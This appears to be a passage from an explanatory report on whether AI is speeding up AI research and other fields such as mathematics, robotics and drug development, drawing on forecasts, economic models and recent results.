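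AI working alone has had more modest success. METR gave several models the NanoGPT problem and estimated the budget a human would have needed to do equally well. Some runs cost more than $10,000, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. The estimate for GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 was zero, because their apparent improvements disappeared when METR retested them. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real progress, but the highest estimate was about $3,000, a budget with which a person would achieve an improvement of little more than 1%. Those models are older than the ones Anthropic was using in October, and the test excluded people working with AI, which is how most research at Anthropic still happens.

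### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks these figures point to a dramatic speedup in AI research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from a doubling of overall progress to estimate how much AI must be helping researchers.

Progress comes partly from more training compute, and growth in compute did not speed up. For total progress to have doubled in speed, methods must therefore be improving more than twice as fast as before. If compute supplied a share s of the earlier progress, methods must now be improving (2 − s) / (1 − s) times as fast, which is 2.5 times if compute supplied a third and 3 times if it supplied half. Cotra uses 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about how much progress sped up and how much AI contributed to the speed-up.

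Researchers also need compute for experiments, and that did not speed up either. Using the square-root formula, Cotra concludes that labour must have become 4 to 9 times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required productivity gain keeps growing. Cotra's final guess is about 10 times, which "lines up surprisingly well" with the staff polls.

The estimate is sensitive to compute's share of earlier progress. If compute was growing fivefold a year and better methods added a further 1.9- to 3.5-fold gain, as recent studies of algorithms suggest, compute supplied 56% to 71% of that progress. Methods would then have to improve 3.3 to 4.5 times as fast, and labour would have to become 11 to 20 times as productive. The less plausible that rise in productivity seems, the more likely it is that something besides AI assistance caused part of the speed-up.

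Cotra then finds that if the boost keeps growing as models improve, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This goes well beyond METR's finding because it requires the loop to be strong enough to speed itself up, which a single doubling of the pace can't establish.

Other forecasters moved in the same direction. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, forecasts from their organisation, the AI Futures Project, had given this at most a 4% chance. All of its forecasters now expect AI in 2027 that a company would choose over the best human researchers, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. Simple extrapolations gave them dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The forecasting model was too cautious, but such a large error also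 shows that it doesn't describe the process well, so its new dates deserve less confidence.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the assessment as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. The doubling is evidence against the view of some economists that scarce compute would cancel out almost any gain in labour, because progress rose when labour sped up, even though compute didn't. Compute could still become the bottleneck later. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR saw no obvious bottleneck ahead, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

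Even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast. That could matter a great deal for AI's lead over other fields. If a freeze in spending cut progress to a quarter of today's rate, this speedup would bring it back to between half and three-quarters of today's rate.

### Is the loop too weak?

Ramez Naam doubts that the feedback loop of AI improving AI can sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI is helping to improve AI and expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to keep going on its own. Naam's main reasons are that ideas get harder to find and that developers have needed exponentially more resources just to maintain the pace.

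The model above lets us compare this with METR's finding. Let f be the strength of the loop, where f = 1 means the loop can just sustain itself. In the simple version, f equals r, and when compute is scarce, f equals r times labour's share in research. If the numbers of human researchers and chips keep growing at their old rates and AI adds to the research effort, then once growth settles down, software improves 1 / (1 − f) times as fast as it would without AI's help.

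If Naam is right, f is between 0.1 and 0.2, so AI should make software progress only 11% to 25% faster. In Cotra's reading of METR, methods improve two to three times as fast, which requires f to be between a half and two-thirds. The two estimates can't both be right unless the speed-up at Anthropic is a temporary gain from adopting new tools. But even Cotra's figures put f below 1, so METR could be right about the past year and Naam could still be right that the loop isn't strong enough to run away, though it would be much closer to doing so than Naam thinks.

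One argument in Naam's September essay, written before METR published its assessment, was that AI progress showed no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's assessment weakens that argument but doesn't refute it, because one doubling is not yet runaway acceleration. Naam used data from OpenAI, but the fastest recent gains seem to have been at Anthropic. Naam also wrote that better data could change the essay's conclusion.

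Another reply is that f could change. AI that helps with 26% of the work contributes less to the loop than AI that does all of it, so a loop that is too weak in 2026 could pass 1 as models take over more tasks. This is probably the best argument on Cotra's side. Whether it works depends on how much the last tasks done by humans slow down the rest.

### Does automating tasks speed up progress?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks those last tasks will matter a lot. In a September 2026 note on Anthropic's automation chart, he argued that delegating tasks to AI is several steps away from an intelligence explosion, and that each step can fail. AI can do a task without automating the process around it, and automating the process doesn't necessarily speed up progress.

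Narayanan cites software engineering as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, which people had expected to make output explode and engineers obsolete. Teams do release software somewhat faster, but it is unclear whether users are getting better products. In science as a whole, individual researchers have likewise become more productive, while collective progress has slowed by most measures. AI could slow it further if everyone consults the same few models and ends up with the same ideas.

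The top level of automation in Anthropic's chart, level 5, was still at 0%. Narayanan expects that even when AI can do every task that someone can specify, people will remain a bottleneck because they will still do the hard-to-define work between tasks, such as deciding which problem matters and noticing that a result doesn't make sense. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* offers some support for this. It presents two case studies and argues that the usual tests cover only narrow tasks with checkable answers. Narayanan gives little weight to agents' current weaknesses, because developers may soon fix them.

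METR's assessment answers part of this argument, because METR measured how good Anthropic's models became, not how many tasks AI completed. If AI caused most of the doubling, automation has already sped up progress in at least one company. Narayanan could reply that benchmark scores are a poor measure of progress, and METR agrees that its finding might not extend to messier work.

A human bottleneck also leaves room for a very large speed-up. If people had to do 10% of the work at their usual pace and AI did the rest instantly, research would go ten times as fast, or twenty times as fast if the human part were 5%. Narayanan's argument is therefore much stronger against an unlimited explosion than against several years of unusually fast progress. Narayanan does not rule out a break with the past. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan's July keynote to machine-learning researchers,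 treats self-improvement as a serious possibility but denies that any single laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

### What to look for in 2027

A second acceleration would be the most informative observation. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's score has been rising by about 29 points a year, compared with about 15 before October 2025. If AI's help is compounding, the next 29 points should take clearly less than a year, even if training compute grows no faster. If the acceleration was only a delayed benefit from reinforcement learning, the score should keep rising at about the same rate. A return towards 15 points a year would support Naam's view, though Anthropic's benchmarks are becoming saturated, which could by itself make progress appear to slow.

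Comparing automation with progress would avoid some of that difficulty. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's chart and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. If the share does rise from 26% to 80% or 90%, Cotra's argument predicts a large further increase in the pace of progress, while Narayanan's predicts a modest one. If the pace hardly changes despite that rise, it will be hard to argue that AI caused most of the first doubling.

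OpenAI and Google also use AI heavily in their research. If that is what sped up Anthropic's progress, theirs should speed up similarly once their internal models are as capable. METR's figure for all developers together would then rise from 1.4 towards 2.

Under this model, the most direct measurement is how long developers take to halve the compute needed for a fixed level of ability. If each halving takes less time than the last while the numbers of researchers and chips grow no faster than before, f is probably above 1. If halvings take longer even as AI takes over the work, f is below 1. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, so Anthropic has at least some of this data. Outsiders would learn a great deal if developers published the dates of past halvings, and competitors would learn fairly little as long as the methods stayed private.

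A deliberate slowdown would make most of these tests much less informative. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to improve its models more slowly. If developers did so, flat scores in 2027 would reflect that decision more than the strength of the loop.

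## Will the rapid progress be in AI or in the fields that use it?

AI research is only one of the fields that AI can speed up. If AI models also help people design better batteries, drugs and robots, those fields could begin to improve faster than AI does.

Solar power and batteries have recently improved by about 20% a year. If AI made research on them five times as fast, they would make five years of improvement in one, a rate of 149% a year (1.2⁵ − 1). AI's time horizon is now growing much faster than that, at about 590% a year, but its growth might fall to about 60% a year if spending on training stopped rising. Another field is therefore most likely to overtake AI if AI speeds up that field and AI's own progress then slows.

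The largest gains from electricity came later, in a field that used it. By 1900 electric motors already turned most of the electricity they used into motion, so they had little room left to become more efficient. In the 1920s American manufacturers rebuilt their factories around electric motors, and factory productivity grew by about 5% a year.

### A technology that helps invent others

In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches studied hybrid corn, which breeders make by inbreeding separate lines of corn and then crossing them. He called it "the invention of a method of inventing", because breeders could use the same technique to develop hybrids for almost any region. But they still had to breed a different hybrid for each one. Iowa's farmers took up hybrid corn in the mid-1930s, while Alabama's started about a decade later, largely because nobody had yet bred a hybrid that suited their conditions.

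When AI automates an ordinary task, such as processing a company's invoices, output per worker rises once and stays at the new level, but when AI serves as a method of inventing and speeds up research, productivity grows at a higher rate from then on. If ordinary automation raised productivity by 10% once, and faster research raised its annual growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, the faster growth would have the larger effect after about 12 years. After 50 years, it would have made productivity 48% higher than it would otherwise have been.

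### The slowest step sets the pace

Most research consists of many steps, and a project can't finish until all of them are done. If AI makes eight years of a ten-year project instantaneous but leaves the rest unchanged, the project still takes two years. Better AI can't make the project more than five times faster unless it also shortens the remaining steps.

The general formula, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, is

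speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a / k)

where a is the share of the work that AI speeds up and k is how many times faster AI does it. With a at 80%, AI that works ten times as fast as people gives a 3.6-fold speed-up, and infinitely fast AI gives only fivefold. Raising a to 90% doubles the limit to tenfold. Past a certain point, it matters much more how many steps AI can do than how quickly it does them.

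However, this limit applies to the time one project takes. A laboratory that spends less time on design can run more projects at once, if it has room for them in the slow steps. AI could also help researchers choose better projects. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved, so doubling the success rate would double the number of new drugs even if trials took as long as they do now.

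### Machines and people as joint inputs

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, developed the bottleneck argument in a paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) conference. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones 2025) treats people and machines as joint inputs to research, where "machines" include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. In its model, people can do every task and machines can do some of them. A research team divides a fixed budget between the two to make the fastest progress.

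Three things determine how much AI helps: the share of tasks it can do, how good it is at them, and how badly a weak step holds back the whole project. The parameter θ represents the last of these. When θ is 1, a team can make up for poor work on one task with good work on another, but when θ is below zero, it mostly can't. Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor earlier estimated θ in hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found it negative in all of them, with a typical value of about −1. They compared teams with different people, not different machines, so the value for AI is less certain.

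At θ = −1, even infinitely productive AI can speed up progress only by

1 / [h × (1 − s)]²

where s is the share of the research budget that now goes to the non-labour tasks AI can do, and h is the fraction of today's human tasks that people would still have to do. Non-labour spending makes up about a third of research budgets in rich countries. The limits are then:

| What infinitely productive AI does | Greatest speed-up |
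|---|---|
| Half of the non-labour tasks | 1.44-fold |
| All of the non-labour tasks | 2.25-fold |
| The same, plus 25% of today's human tasks | 4-fold |
| The same, plus 50% of today's human tasks | 9-fold |
| The same, plus 90% of today's human tasks | 225-fold |

The formula has a square because AI saves both time and money. If tasks that use up a third of the budget become free and instant, the remaining work takes two-thirds as long, which is a 1.5-fold gain. The team can also spend the money it saves on that remaining work, which gives another 1.5-fold gain and 2.25-fold overall. By the same reasoning, the fivefold limit in the ten-year project could rise to 25-fold, but only if more money speeds up the slow steps. A laboratory can use the money to hire more technicians, but it cannot shorten a year-long trial to a month.

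Jones's main result is that the share of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. A tenfold acceleration is impossible unless AI takes over about half of the tasks that people now do. If it took over 60%, it would have to be about 100 times as productive as today's research machines to reach that acceleration, and if it took over 80%, only about ten times. Jones points out that a computer can finish in a minute a statistical calculation that would take a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced thousands of times faster. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, likewise transformed one step in drug design without greatly speeding up the whole process.

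A second bottleneck is the part of the economy that AI doesn't make more productive. Suppose AI raises productivity growth from 2% to 20% a year in half of the economy and leaves it at 2% in the other half. Average growth is 11% at first. But as goods from the fast half become cheaper, people tend to spend a growing share of their income on the slow half, and the average falls back towards 2%.

Even the smallest speed-up in the table, applied to the whole economy, would raise productivity growth from 1.8% to about 2.6% a year. Over 150 years, living standards would rise almost 50-fold instead of about 15-fold.

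The model is weak because it assumes a fixed list of tasks. Researchers sometimes find a way to skip a slow step, as car makers did when they replaced many crash tests with computer simulations. The calculator and the microscope are also an imperfect guide to AI, because each did only a few tasks and AI may do most tasks. Jones's formula allows for this, since it gives a 225-fold speed-up if AI does 90% of human tasks. The disagreement is over how close each field can get to that.

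### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

Jones wrote in 2025 that AI could multiply progress enormously in fields where thinking is nearly all of the work, such as pure mathematics. Results in 2026 supported this. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them, then counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. Thirty-two had been resolved in the previous six months, most by AI systems or people working closely with them. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and at least 68 times the average rate over those years. The previous record for a single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

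Counting mentions favours old problems that many mathematicians have written about, and it doesn't measure how useful a solution is. But it avoids one bias, because the ranking doesn't depend on which problems AI companies chose to announce.

Counterexamples, which can require more searching than insight, don't appear to explain AI's success. Among the top 300 problems, they made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports a similar share, 21%, for OpenAI's October release of results on 372 problems. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems. Of the 372, it fully solved 63% and proved special cases of another 27%. It later withdrew three proofs and repaired 14.

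Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, OpenAI spent between $400,000 and $4 million on all 4,000 problems. Anyone with a subscription can now use the method. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) describes pasting an open problem into a leading model, adding a few words of encouragement and waiting "an hour or two".

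Solving problems faster has exposed other limits on progress in mathematics. Tao (2026), a leading mathematician, warns that AI is using up good open problems faster than people can replace them. New problems are easy to invent, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but mathematicians would learn nothing from the solutions to most of them. Mathematicians also need time to understand the answers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's 372 results, but in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he has no doubt that some would lead to useful things if mathematicians absorbed the ideas in them.

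Theoretical computer science shows the same gap between discovery and use. Its best-known AI result concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no choices can be made so that every condition on a list is met. Each condition gives a required answer for up to three of the choices and is met if at least one of those answers matches. Trying all the combinations takes 2ⁿ steps. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, where c is a fixed number above zero.

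In October 2026 OpenAI disproved the exponential time hypothesis with a 3-SAT algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, the number of variables. An internal Claude model discovered another refutation, which Anthropic published in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both companies had their proofs checked in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

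The hypothesis had supported many other results about which problems are hard, so its failure is a major discovery, but it does not yet improve practical computing. Fortnow explains that the algorithm gives no improvement on the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm still tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, compared with about 80 for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

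### Robotics

A robot's designers can see within minutes whether it has completed a task, but the test requires a robot or a simulation good enough to replace one. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model. In a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That rate is impressive for a demonstration, but at one attempt a minute the robot would fail two or three times an hour, which could be expensive on a production line.

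General-purpose language models can also control robots, though less well. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested several of them on ten tasks that involved controlling a simulated humanoid. The best performer, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, can solve research problems in mathematics but succeeded in only 61 of 100 test episodes.

### Drug development

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), used AI to find both the biological target and the molecule. In September, the company gave the drug to the first patient in what it calls the world's first Phase 3 trial of a drug discovered using generative AI. Phase 3 is the large, final stage of testing before a company applies for approval.

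The trial will recruit 320 patients at 47 centres in China and treat them for 52 weeks, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026). Neither patients nor doctors will know who is taking the drug and who a placebo. The main measure is how quickly patients lose lung capacity. Untreated patients typically lose around 200 millilitres a year, and one person's readings can easily differ by 100 millilitres between visits, so a trial of a few weeks could miss a real benefit. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

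Insilico says it took about 18 months to get from the target to a molecule ready for preclinical testing, a stage that often takes four years or more. The project began in 2019 and might end in approval around 2030. AI has probably saved a few years at that stage, but there is little left to save. If those 18 months had taken no time, the whole project would have been only about 1.2 times as fast.

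### Why the fields come in this order

Progress depends on how quickly and cheaply people can find out whether an idea works. If each attempt took three hours, a single AI model could make over 2,900 attempts at mathematics problems in the time one patient spends in the trial of the drug rentosertib. A computer can check many of the answers, and the developer can run thousands of copies of the model at once without laboratories or patients.

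Fast feedback also helps with reinforcement learning, so the proof checkers that speed up mathematical research can make the models better at mathematics. Robots generate training data more slowly, and simulations leave out some of the friction, wear and clutter of a real factory. No simulation of the human body is accurate enough to replace trials of new drugs.

AI should speed up AI research more than it speeds up research on batteries or drugs, because AI researchers can test many ideas on small models within hours or days. This favours faster progress in AI than in the fields that use it. Other fields would have their best chance of progressing faster than AI if AI ran into limits, such as a shortage of money for chips, while people were still learning to use existing models.

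### Inventions and economic effects so far

Governments granted 107,279 AI patents in 2025, about 5% of the roughly two million patents of all kinds. That share leaves out drugs and materials that AI helped to invent, as well as the mathematical results, which cannot be patented. There is a good case that AI passes the invention test in mathematics, but nobody has comparable evidence for technology as a whole.

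The impact test depends on how much AI is used. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, and the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no higher than in the previous survey. Surveys of AI use count a company that uses a chatbot for emails the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI, so they probably exaggerate how deeply AI has spread.

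In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published in November 2026, the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised American output by about 0.3%. The figure rises to about 0.6% if it includes the stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and leads them to spend more. The effect is small for such a large investment because most of the money is spent on imports, mainly chips and other equipment.

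These gains come from building AI rather than using it. Spending the same money on empty office towers would also raise a country's output for a while. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". AI might already be the most important new technology for investment, but it hasn't passed the impact test on productivity. That could change, as it did for earlier general-purpose technologies.

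### The case for slow spread

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is likely to spread over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products and adopting those products, and argue that adoption is limited by how quickly organisations can change. They expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. They cite a widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which missed two-thirds of cases in an independent test.

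An essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil predicts that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Forecasters wait months or years to learn whether they were right, so forecasting is the kind of field where AI should be hardest to improve. These events may also be unpredictable, no matter how intelligent the forecaster is.

Jason Crawford's account of steam power for Roots of Progress helps explain why such transitions take so long. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Its up-and-down motion was no use for turning machinery, so some factory owners used the engine to pump water uphill to drive a water wheel. Engines took about a century to become light and efficient enough for ships and trains. Farmers were still ploughing with horses 200 years after Newcomen because steam engines were too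 heavy for soft soil, and petrol tractors had yet to replace them. Railways even increased the number of horses at first, because horses carried goods to and from the station. In the same way, AI that designs thousands of promising drugs could increase the demand for people who run trials.

The economist Eli Dourado puts more weight on regulation. He argued in 2023 that computers and the internet had failed to transform housing, energy, transport and health mainly because of political obstacles. Land-use rules limit housing, for example, and permits delay power lines. He cites figures from the medical news outlet STAT showing that the cost of clinical trials has risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient. At that price, a trial the size of rentosertib's would cost $160 million, though trials in China are usually cheaper. He adds that AI could transform the media but hardly affect the economy,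 since the media are only about 2% of world output.

As a teenager in the late 1990s, Dourado watched a clip of a surfer at about one frame a second and decided that online video would never work. Dourado admits that this was wrong, but says it would have been correct to predict that online video would do little for economic growth.

### The case for broad, rapid change

Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He accepts that experiments take time and that intelligence has diminishing returns, but expects AI to find ways around many of the obstacles. He argues that clinical trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work.

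Statistics partly support this. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that worked twice as well as another could be tested on a quarter as many patients. Companies and regulators can also move much faster in an emergency, as they did when Covid-19 vaccines went from design to authorisation in less than a year. But the vaccine trials had results within months because infections were so common, an advantage that rentosertib lacks. A trial of a better drug for lung scarring would need fewer patients, but doctors would still want to know whether the benefit lasted.

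In Jones's model, AI would have to take over about half of biologists' tasks to produce Amodei's tenfold acceleration. It could pass that threshold if it works as a full biologist, as Amodei expects, designing experiments and directing people or robots to carry them out. But however intelligent AI becomes, it will fall short if much of the work turns out to be handling cells, animals and patients.

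William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in a few years. They point out that the number of human researchers grows by only a few per cent a year, while developers could multiply the number of AI researchers many times over in a year. Even if each additional researcher contributed much less than the last, total research output could grow extremely quickly.

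Jones's formula is a good reply to this as long as people have to do a substantial share of the work, because the limits in the table already assume an unlimited number of perfect AI researchers. Forethought answers that AI will eventually do the physical work too. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe AI first directing human workers and later running robots that build more robots. Supporters of this view can also reply to Crawford that AI can spread faster than steam engines did because it reaches users over networks and devices they already have. This advantage is much greater for software than for factories, where companies still have to buy the robots and redesign the work.

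The case for rapid change outside mathematics and software therefore depends heavily on robots. They would have to fail much less often than once in 25 attempts, but their developers get results quickly enough to make fast improvement plausible. Capable robots could run laboratories day and night, build data centres and power plants, and make more robots, but they would do much less to shorten a 52-week drug trial.
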